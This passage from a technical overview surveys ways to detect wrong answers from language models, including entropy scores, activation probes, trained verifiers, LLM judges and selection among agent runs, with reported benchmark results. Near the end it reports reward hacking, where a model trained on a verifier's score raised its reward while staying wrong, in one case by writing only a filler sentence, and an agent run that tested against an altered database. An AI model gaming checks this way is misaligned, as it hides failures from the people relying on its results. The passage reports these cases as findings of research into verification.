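An entropy score has no single pair of error rates, because the number of right and wrong answers it flags depends on the threshold. Researchers usually compare such detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right answers flagged at every possible threshold. Althoubi applied the same measure to agreement. For an entropy score, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 again means chance.

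For example, three right answers might have entropies of 0, 0 and 0.33, and two wrong answers entropies of 0.80 and 0. The first wrong answer scores above all three right ones, which earns three points. The second ties with two, for half a point each, and falls below the third. The total is four points out of six, an AUROC of 0.67. AUROC doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong, so a developer still needs to choose a threshold and measure how many errors fall below it.

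In the original tests, semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The models were from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, all now several generations old.

### Newer models and cheaper signals

Results on more recent models vary widely with the type of question. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy on Llama 3.2 3B reached an AUROC of 0.88 for trivia questions but 0.69 for medical ones. On Qwen3 4B, the figures were 0.84 and 0.65.

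*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. The table shows AUROC for six of the detectors, averaged over the question-answering datasets.

| Detector | What it needs | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Several samples, token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
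| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | Several samples | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Average token probability | One answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | One answer and a short query | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Activations | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | Activations | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

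Semantic entropy does much worse here than in the original tests. Some of the difference probably comes from the set-up. Li and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten, and they included multiple-choice questions, which don't require grouping free text by meaning. They also included TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions that a model may well repeat in every sample. Even so, the average token probability of a single answer beat semantic entropy on all four models with a fraction of the computation. A developer with access to token probabilities should try averaging them first.

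The last two rows use the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as it processes a token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) proposed training one to predict whether semantic entropy would be high or low. Training requires repeated sampling but no answer key, and the trained probe needs only one pass through the model. It can also predict from the question alone, before the model has written anything. The entropy probes did better on unfamiliar tasks than probes trained on right and wrong answers, but worse on questions like those in the latter's training data.

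It is unclear how much accuracy is lost by using a probe instead of full sampling. On trivia questions with Llama 3.2 3B, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* reports 0.72 for the probe, well below the 0.88 for full sampling. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the probe equalled or beat semantic entropy on every model. This may be because five samples are too few to measure entropy well, or because the activations carry information about correctness that sampling does not reveal. Li and colleagues also trained and tested on different questions from the same datasets, which favours probes. Probes require access to the model's internals, which most customers of closed models don't have.

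All these models are small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to frontier systems.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers that may change when the model is sampled again. They state that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how badly detectors perform on such errors.

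For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. They then built two test sets with equal numbers of errors, one containing only self-consistent errors and the other only errors where the samples varied in meaning, and added correct answers to both. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

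| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (ten new samples) | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

A score of 0.46 is slightly worse than chance. These errors hardly ever vary between samples, while correct answers sometimes vary a little, so the errors look slightly safer, as the wrong answer with zero entropy did in the small example. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples and 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that were repeated.

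This failure follows largely from the definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agree, so a detector that looks for disagreement finds none. More informatively, the other detectors also got worse, including the probe, which does not compare samples. The model's activations evidently distinguish these errors from right answers less clearly than they do other errors.

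How much this matters depends on how common repeated errors are. Tan and colleagues found that, among Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the total. If a quarter of a model's errors are repeated, the AUROCs of 0.88 for varying errors and 0.46 for repeated ones average about 0.78. If three quarters are repeated, the average is about 0.57. Semantic entropy can therefore look worse on a stronger model even if it catches varying errors as well as before. Reasoning may add to the problem, since Althoubi found that it makes a model's wrong answers coincide more often.

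*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a similar failure among answers to which the model assigned a probability of at least 95%. Agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which needs no extra samples, did better, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73.

### Whether a second model can catch repeated errors

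An obvious response is to add a different model, which may not make the same errors. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. That figure probably understates how often the two models share errors, because it excludes cases where Llama gave the same wrong answer in only some samples. Llama was also five times the size of Qwen.

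To use the difference, Tan and colleagues give the generator's answer to a second model, train a probe on that model's activations, and combine the two probes' scores:

score = (1 − λ) × (generator's probe) + λ × (second model's probe)

They choose the weight λ on separate validation questions. The second model only has to read the answer, which takes much less compute than generating samples of its own. When they trained and tested on the same dataset, the combined score on repeated errors ranged from 0.81 to 0.93, which was 0.04 to 0.10 below its score on varying errors.

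Much of the gain may come from the second model's greater knowledge. On Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors, the generator's own probe scored 0.825. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised the score to 0.879. Adding Qwen2.5-72B instead raised it to 0.869, but the best λ was 1, so the generator's activations contributed nothing. A developer who can run such a large model on every answer might do better to let it write the answers. Adding Llama 3.2 3B, which is smaller than the generator, raised the score to 0.845, although the small model's probe alone scored only 0.813. A second model can therefore improve detection without being stronger than the generator, but the improvement is small.

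A simpler check measures the probability that a second model assigns to the generator's exact words. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) presents this as a complement to sampling that needs little compute, and does not claim that it always works better. In an early attempt, Manakul and colleagues scored GPT-3's sentences by their average token probability under LLaMA-30B and got 75.4, barely above the 73.0 of random flagging. They suspected that unfamiliar phrasing, as well as false content, lowered the probabilities.

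For stronger models, the best evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Ding compared the majority answers of gpt-4.1 with those of three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When gpt-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 of 14 for Sonnet 4.6 and 6 of 12 for Opus 4.7. The models' preferences for certain answer letters would alone produce a match in only 27% to 38% of cases, though the excess for Opus could be due to chance.

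Ding's counts also show what would happen if a system accepted an answer whenever two models agreed. Each Claude model agreed with gpt-4.1 on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions (48% to 63%), and 6 to 10 of those shared answers were wrong. Between a fifth and just under half of the accepted answers would be wrong. The second model helps, since gpt-4.1 alone was wrong about half the time on GPQA, but the system would have to set aside between a third and a half of all questions. Free text might give better results, because two models are less likely to produce the same wrong sentence by chance than to pick the same one of three wrong options. The answer key may also be wrong on one question, where it gives B and all four models chose D.

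## Verifiers that score an answer or its steps

A scoring verifier learns from examples of right and wrong solutions to estimate how likely a new solution is to be correct, whereas agreement between samples or models shows only which answers models tend to give. The probes that Li and colleagues trained on right and wrong answers work similarly, but they need access to a model's activations. Most scoring verifiers are separate language models that need only the text of the question and the solution, so developers can also use them on a closed model's output.

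### Learning a score from labelled solutions

A developer builds a scoring verifier in four steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers and sample many solutions to each from a generator.
2. Label each solution correct or incorrect, usually with a program that compares its final answer with the known one.
3. Train a model to predict the label from the question and the solution.
4. On a new question, run the model over each solution and read off its score.

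A verifier has a small layer that outputs a single number, either in place of or in addition to the layer that gives next-token probabilities. It writes no text, so it needs only one pass over a solution.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used this recipe on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems published in the same paper. They trained GPT-3 models to solve the problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and trained a verifier of the same size on those solutions. On each test problem, the verifier scored 100 new solutions and the system returned the one with the highest score. With 6 billion parameters each, the generator and verifier solved slightly more problems than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, so adding the verifier helped about as much as making the generator thirty times larger.

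The verifier did not help when there were few training problems. Cobbe and colleagues think it overfitted to the correct answers. A verifier trained on 100 solutions to one problem can predict every label by memorising that problem's answer, without learning anything about reasoning. Training it to output a score after every token, rather than only at the end, reduced this problem. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suggest the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

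The labels also contain errors. If a solution reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out, the program labels it correct, and the verifier learns to give such reasoning a high score.

Some newer verifiers learn from comparisons instead of single labels. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, pair each correct solution i with each incorrect solution j and minimise

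loss = −log σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and r is the verifier's score. If the correct solution scores 2 and the incorrect one 0, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are the other way round, it is 2.13. Apart from a small extra term that keeps scores near zero, only the difference matters, so training teaches the verifier to rank solutions but gives a score of 2 no fixed meaning. A developer who wants to accept or reject single answers has to find a suitable threshold on labelled examples.

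### Scoring each step

The verifiers described so far are outcome verifiers, whose training labels usually depend only on the final answer. Process verifiers score each step. Researchers usually call them outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models (PRMs), because developers also use their scores as rewards when training generators.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label the steps in a GPT-4-based model's solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. The annotators marked each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous and stopped at the first incorrect one. The training set, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To make the labels more informative, Lightman and colleagues favoured solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current verifier. In smaller experiments,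 labels were about 2.6 times as useful with this kind of selection as with random selection.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" moved 4,500 of the MATH test problems into the training set and kept the other 500, now known as MATH-500, for testing. Choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the process verifier picked a correct one for 78.2% of the 500 problems. The outcome verifier did only slightly better than a majority vote. The table shows results with 100 samples per problem on exams released after the generator's training data was collected. The AP exams are for US high-school students, and the AMC is a mathematics competition.

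| Exam | Problems | Plain vote | Outcome verifier | Process verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The outcome verifier scored lower than majority voting on all three AP exams and higher only on the AMC, where the most common answer was usually wrong. A verifier helps most on such questions because it can choose a correct answer that appears in only a few samples.

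The two verifiers had different training data, so this was not a fair test of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions, which the large process verifier labeled in place of human annotators. Step labels again produced better verifiers than outcome labels, at every amount of data. Outcome labels also worked better when the large verifier assigned them than when they were based on the final answer alone, probably because it caught solutions that had reached the right answer by luck.

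Earlier work on grade-school problems had found little difference between supervising final answers and supervising steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) explains that a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so a verifier trained on final answers learns to approximate one trained on steps. The paper predicts a larger difference in other subjects.

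### Step labels without annotators

Expert step labels are expensive, and *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes them as difficult to scale. Developers usually check instead whether the generator can still reach the known answer from a given step. Suppose a solution has four steps and the developer samples eight continuations after each one. Six reach the right answer from step 1, five from step 2, and none from step 3 or step 4. The method marks step 3 as the first wrong step. According to Venktesh and colleagues, many systems count a step as correct if any of a fixed number of continuations succeeds, and discard everything after the first failure. Others train the verifier to predict the share of continuations that succeed.

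Such labels reflect the generator's ability as well as the step's correctness. A correct step in a hard problem looks wrong if the generator can't finish the solution from there, and an error goes undetected if a continuation corrects it. The method still needs a known final answer. Venktesh and colleagues describe two alternatives. AutoCV first trains an outcome verifier, then treats a sharp drop in the verifier's confidence after a step as a sign of an error. FOVER takes its step labels from formal verification tools.

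Human labels also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses the dataset, training a process verifier on a fifth of it together with solutions that have only outcome labels.

### Turning step scores into one score

A process verifier has to combine its step scores to compare whole solutions. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, the product is the probability that every step is correct. Another common rule is to use the lowest score.

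The two rules can rank solutions differently. A solution of ten steps that each score 0.95 has a product of 0.60 and a minimum of 0.95, while one of three steps that score 0.98, 0.65 and 0.98 has a product of 0.62 and a minimum of 0.65. The long solution ranks clearly higher by the minimum, but the short one ranks slightly higher by the product, despite its doubtful step, because small doubts add up over ten steps.

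The choice of how to combine step scores should also depend on what the verifier learned to predict. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses the lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which learned to find the first error. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates at each step the chance that the solution will succeed, so the paper uses its score for the last step.

### Best-of-N and the weighted vote

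Once every solution has a score, a system can choose an answer in several ways. Best-of-N returns the answer of the highest-scoring solution:

â = the answer of solution i*, where i* = argmaxᵢ rᵢ

The weighted vote adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

â = argmaxₐ Σ rᵢ, summed over the solutions i with aᵢ = a

The scores must be positive for this, for instance between 0 and 1. If every solution has the same score, the weighted vote is the plain vote. Suppose three of four samples give answer A and one gives answer B:

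| Answer | Scores | Highest score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.50 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Best-of-N returns B and the weighted vote returns A. Best-of-N can select a correct answer that appeared only once, but one wrong solution that the verifier scores too highly is enough to make it return a wrong answer. A single bad score is much less likely to change the result of the weighted vote, though the vote can still return a wrong answer if the generator repeats the same mistake.

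There are also compromises between the two. Cobbe and colleagues let only the highest-scoring solutions vote, and with 100 samples it worked best to admit the top three to five. Montgomery and colleagues also test pessimistic verification, which takes the average score for each answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger for rare answers:

average score − α ln N / (nₐ + 1)

where nₐ is the number of samples that gave answer a. With their setting of α = 0.5, A gets 0.50 − 0.17 = 0.33 and B gets 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, so B wins. A would win only if α were above about 1.15.

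### A small verifier under a fixed budget

Montgomery and colleagues tested these rules with a verifier of only 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled solutions to 32,000 mathematics problems from ten models and labelled them by final answer. They dropped problems that all ten models got right or all ten got wrong, because these gave no right and wrong solutions to compare. This left 11,420 problems. The verifier saw only the final write-up of each solution, not the long reasoning before it. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the verifier chose among 32 solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

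| Rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Plain vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Best-of-32 lost to the plain vote on all three mathematics tests. Its accuracy stalled or fell as the number of samples grew, as Cobbe and colleagues had also found beyond 400 samples. The weighted vote beat the plain vote by no more than 2.2 points, which is less than one problem on the 30-problem AIME 2025. The gain is more convincing because it appears on all four tests, including GPQA, whose science questions the verifier was not trained on. Althoubi found no such gain from the generator's own confidence, which suggests that a separately trained verifier adds information that the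 generator's probabilities lack.

This small gain requires very little extra computation. Scoring 32 solutions added 2% to the computation needed to generate them, and took 1.7 seconds on a single GPU after 24 minutes of sampling. Montgomery and colleagues compared this with Heimdall, a generative verifier, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Checking each solution once with Heimdall took over 50% more computation than generating all 32.

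With a fixed compute budget, checking solutions leaves less compute for sampling them. At a limit of 13.8 minutes per AIME 2025 problem, the small verifier combined with voting was 15.3 points more accurate than Heimdall. Montgomery and colleagues' timings explain most of this gap. In about 14 minutes, a system can sample and score 16 solutions, or sample two and have Heimdall check each of them twice. Two solutions often won't include a correct answer for the verifier to select. Above roughly 22.5 minutes per problem, extra samples added little and Heimdall was more accurate. The result is therefore about how to use limited compute, and doesn't show that the small verifier judges solutions better.

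### Finding the first wrong step

Several benchmarks test whether a verifier can locate an error, which is harder than detecting that a solution contains one. A process verifier can try to do this by flagging the first step whose score falls below a threshold. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) studies generative verifiers on the benchmarks ProcessBench and Hard2Verify and distinguishes three kinds of failure. If a solution contains an error, the verifier may accept every step, which is a false acceptance, or flag the wrong step. If the solution is correct, the verifier may reject a sound step. Flagging the wrong step is harmless if the system only blocks bad solutions, but not if another model then tries to repair the solution from that step.

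Benchmarks also differ in how they treat the steps after an error. PRM800K has no labels beyond the first wrong step. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which covers open-ended problems from advanced mathematics, requires a verdict on every step and counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier mistake. If step 2 contains a wrong sum and step 3 correctly doubles it, step 3 also counts as wrong, although a verifier that checks each step's arithmetic on its own would pass it.

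Tiwari and colleagues altered solutions from ProcessBench to find out what process verifiers respond to. Rewording a solution hardly changed the Qwen and Skywork verifiers' scores, which is the desired result. But the Qwen verifier's score often stayed high when they replaced the question with an unrelated one. When they inserted an unfounded assumption into the reasoning, the Qwen verifier's score fell to near zero for some solutions and did not change for many others. The Skywork verifier's scores fell less overall. Some of the scores that stayed high may be reasonable. In one example, the inserted text assumes without justification that two numbers are greater than 20, but this need not affect the answer.

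### How often they err

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues measured both error rates for three scoring verifiers in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025). For mathematics, they took about 1,500 correct answers to GSM8K problems, made half of them wrong by changing numbers, and used a threshold to turn the verifiers' scores into accept or reject. They made the code answers wrong by adding bugs. The last two columns apply the odds calculation for checkers, with precision calculated for a generator that is right 70% of the time.

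| Verifier | Task | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Odds multiplied by | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | Mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 30 | 98.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 3.1 | 88.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Code | 53% | 23.3% | 1.4 | 77.2% |

AceMath-7B-RM looks excellent if accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake, but in a set of 1,000 answers with 700 correct, it would reject 274 of the correct ones. This 39.2% false rejection rate matters less when the verifier only ranks solutions, because a correct solution can fall below the threshold and still score higher than the wrong ones. RM-Mistral-7B accepts more than half of the buggy programs, so its approval is weak evidence that a program is correct.

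The 2.0% is probably too optimistic for real use, because changing a number in a correct solution tends to leave a visible inconsistency, whereas a generator's own mistakes usually fit the text around them. El Mansouri and colleagues' training results also suggest this. In reinforcement learning, a model learns to produce outputs that earn a higher reward. By their theory, the strength of the reward signal is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which is 0.59 for AceMath-7B-RM and 0.46 for Llama3.1-8B-ORM. But when they used the uncorrected scores as rewards with one training method, both generators they tried ended up less accurate with AceMath than with Llama3.1-8B-ORM. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, reached 52.5% with AceMath and 64.0% with the other verifier. The measured error rates evidently did not describe how AceMath performed on the generators' own answers.

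A harder test is to let a generator search for whatever the verifier likes. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems with a process verifier's score as its only reward. With the small Skywork verifier, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. They then reworded the trained model's solutions to problems it had not trained on, keeping the mathematics the same:

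| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 43% of that gain (0.169). The remaining 57% did not come from better mathematics either, since nearly all the answers were still wrong. Rewording had barely affected scores in the earlier test on ordinary solutions, so a verifier's scores can appear unaffected by style until a generator learns which style scores well. But the earlier test used a larger Skywork verifier, which may explain part of the difference. The generator was also very weak for AIME problems and had few correct solutions to learn from.

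The model trained with the Qwen verifier stopped solving problems and wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step". It received the maximum reward because that sentence contained no mathematics and therefore no mathematical errors. Gupta and Joshi list another case, in which a model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31% when a process verifier supplied the reward. Choosing the best of a few samples exploits a verifier's errors much less than training does, but it also favours outputs that the verifier overrates.

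### Subjects without labels

Nearly all these verifiers judge mathematics, where a program can easily produce labels. Tests can label code, but they pass some wrong programs, so some of the labels are wrong. Medical advice, essays and customer service replies usually have no answer key. The online shop could ask its staff to label several thousand replies, but after the return limit dropped from 60 days to 30, a verifier trained on the old labels would have approved replies that gave the old limit.

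Venktesh and colleagues describe VersaPRM, an attempt to cover more subjects. It adds synthetic reasoning with step labels to MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many fields, so it still starts from questions with known answers. Gupta and Joshi note that in medicine, science and open-ended writing, developers use LLM judges and rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer), but the criteria may be wrong.

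People can also compare two responses to almost any request and say which they prefer, and many reward models learn from such comparisons. A preference is weaker evidence than a correctness label, because people may prefer a confident answer to a correct one. *HARVE* (2026) gave eight openly available reward models pairs of responses, one good and one written to exploit weaknesses in the scoring. The models' average rates of scoring the good response higher ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Some models did especially badly in a category called hedge stripping, where GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the good response higher in only 21.4% of pairs. Larger models were not reliably better, since one with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than several with 3 to 8 billion.

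## Verifiers that reason before they give a verdict

A scoring verifier writes no text, so it can't redo a long calculation or work through a counterexample step by step. A generative verifier is a language model that writes out a check of the answer before giving a verdict. For the cyclist who stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end of a 60-mile trip, it might write that the second stop is at mile 45, so the stops are 45 − 20 = 25 miles apart and the proposed answer of 40 is wrong. Writing the check takes far more computation than producing a score, but it lets the verifier build on its own intermediate results, and a developer can sample several checks of the same answer and combine them.

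### Prompted judges and trained verifiers

The simplest generative verifier is an LLM judge, a general model prompted with the question, the answer and grading instructions. The online shop could set one up in an afternoon by describing what a good reply looks like. It would need no labelled replies, which is why judges are common in subjects without answer keys. A judge can grade a single output or compare two.

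Developers can also train a model for the job. Lunjun Zhang and colleagues introduced an influential recipe in *Generative Verifiers* (2024), which Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, describe and use:

1. Sample several solutions to problems with known answers.
2. Have a stronger model write a step-by-step check of each solution, ending in "Yes" or "No". This model sees the reference solution, so its checks are more accurate.
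3. Discard the checks that reach the wrong verdict, and keep equal numbers of "Yes" and "No".
4. Train the verifier to write such checks without the reference solution.

To score a new solution y to a problem x, the verifier writes a check v, and the score is the probability that it then gives to the word "Yes". The system repeats this V times and takes the average:

r(x, y) = (1/V) Σₖ p(Yes | x, y, vₖ)

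If three checks end with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the solution scores their average, 0.6. Averaging reduces the effect of one careless check, but like a vote among answers, it can't remove a mistake that every check repeats. Singhi and colleagues found that counting the "Yes" verdicts also works well. In their tests, a trained verifier consistently did better than the same model with only a prompt, and needed much less computation to reach the same accuracy.

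### Expected scores instead of the likeliest score

Many judges score outputs on a short scale, such as 1 to 5, and often give two outputs the same score. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, measured this on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of 89 command-line tasks for AI agents. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the records of two attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed. Used as an ordinary judge, the model gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons.

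Their remedy uses the probabilities behind the score. Just before a model writes its grade, it assigns a probability to every possible grade. An ordinary judge reports the likeliest one, while LLM-as-a-Verifier takes the average of all grades, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge rates two outputs as follows:

| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Likeliest score | Expected score |
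|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4 | 4.2 |
| Second output | 30% | 60% | 10% | 4 | 3.8 |

The ordinary judge gives both outputs a 4. The first has a higher expected score because the model put most of its remaining probability on 5 for that output and on 3 for the other.

The full method averages over repeated evaluations and separate criteria as well:

R(x, τ) = (1/CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, τ) φ(v_g)

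Here x is the task, τ the attempt, C the number of criteria and K the number of evaluations per criterion. The innermost sum runs over the possible grades v_g, and φ(v_g) is the value of each grade. For coding agents, the three criteria are whether the attempt meets every requirement of the task, whether its output has the expected form, and whether its logs are free of signs of failure.

Kwok and colleagues varied these settings one at a time. They measured pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the successful attempt gets the higher score.

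| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 20 possible grades | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 to 16 evaluations | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From one criterion to three | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

### What breaking a tie is worth

Pairwise accuracy counts a tie as a miss, so any method of breaking ties will raise it, even a coin toss. One of Kwok and colleagues' experiments allows a comparison between coin tosses and expected scores. GPT-5.5 does not expose its token probabilities, so they had it write an analysis and a grade from 1 to 10, then passed the analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash and computed expected scores from Gemini's probabilities. The coin-toss column in the table counts half of GPT-5.5's ties as correct.

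| Evaluations | GPT-5.5's grades | Ties | GPT-5.5's grades with a coin toss | Expected scores from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The expected scores look about five points better after one evaluation, but choosing between tied attempts at random would have done just as well. In this experiment at least, the expected scores did not help identify which of two tied attempts was right.

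Results were more favourable on a single task, in which an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In the successful attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs directly. In the failed attempt, it gave up on the original query and tested against an altered copy of the database. Gemini reliably identified this flaw in its written analysis but described it mildly. Over 100 evaluations, the ordinary judge ranked the successful attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. Breaking those ties by coin toss would give about 56 correct rankings. Using expected scores on a 20-point scale gave 77 correct rankings.

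They also ranked the failed attempt higher 23 times, which the ordinary judge never did. For a system that has to pick one of the two, 77 correct choices are better than 56. A system that can send ties to a person or run further tests might do better with the judge that ties.

### Choosing among whole agent runs

An agent's run is the full record of its commands and their results, which may span hundreds of steps. No two runs are identical, so a system can't take a vote among them, and a checker that reads only the final message may miss earlier mistakes. Kwok and colleagues therefore give the verifier two whole runs at a time.

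Comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 10 for five runs and 190 for twenty. To save some of these, they use a tournament:

1. Put the runs in a random circle and compare each with its two neighbours. Every run appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels out any preference the model has for one position.
2. Select the k runs with the best results so far as pivots.
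3. Compare all other runs with the pivots, and the pivots with each other.
4. Return the run with the highest average result.

A comparison does not give a plain win or loss. The method rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and converts the difference into a probability that run i is better than run j:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))

The expected scores of 4.2 and 3.8 on a five-point scale become 0.8 and 0.7 after rescaling, so the first output gets 0.525 of a win and the second gets 0.475. Even the largest possible difference gives the better output only 0.73 of a win, so no single comparison can decide the tournament.

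With 20 runs per task on Terminal-Bench, a single run succeeded 52.6% of the time. Choosing a run by a full set of comparisons raised this to 67.4%. The tournament reached 65.8% with one pivot and about a fifth of the comparisons. Using nine pivots took nearly three quarters of the comparisons and raised the rate only to 67.1%, so one pivot is the better choice.

The main benchmark results use smaller pools. The last column shows how often at least one run in the pool succeeded, which is the success rate that perfect selection would achieve.

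| Benchmark | Runs to choose from | Average run | Chosen run | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | Five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | One each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Kwok and colleagues also report that perfect selection would solve 98.9% of Terminal-Bench V2. That figure pools the runs of every agent on the public leaderboard, but the verifier chose among only five runs by one model. The ceiling for those five runs was 92.1%, and the verifier closed a little over a third of the gap, solving about three more of the 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified it closed a quarter of the gap, and its 78.2% is only 1.4 points above what Claude Opus 4.5 achieved alone. SWE-bench Verified also counts a task as solved if the patch passes the tests, and some passing patches are wrong.

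In other fields, the same method raised the success rate on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks in a simulated patient-record system, from 70.2% to 73.3% with five runs by Claude Opus 4.8. Given pairs of robot videos, it picked the one showing more progress in 87.4% of cases, compared with 70.8% when the same model served as an ordinary judge. Breaking ties at random would close that gap only if a third of all pairs were tied, so expected scores, repetition or both probably help here.

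Selecting among runs also takes compute. With three criteria and eight evaluations of each, comparing two runs takes 24 evaluations, and comparing all ten pairs among five runs takes 240. Each evaluation has to process two complete runs.

### Checking a run before it ends

A verifier can also score an agent's actions during a run. Kwok and colleagues sampled several candidates for each action and had the verifier choose one. With nine candidates instead of one, the success rate rose from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench and from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, another agent benchmark. Checking each action can stop a harmful command before the agent executes it, whereas choosing among finished runs is safe only if each run took place in a disposable copy of the system.

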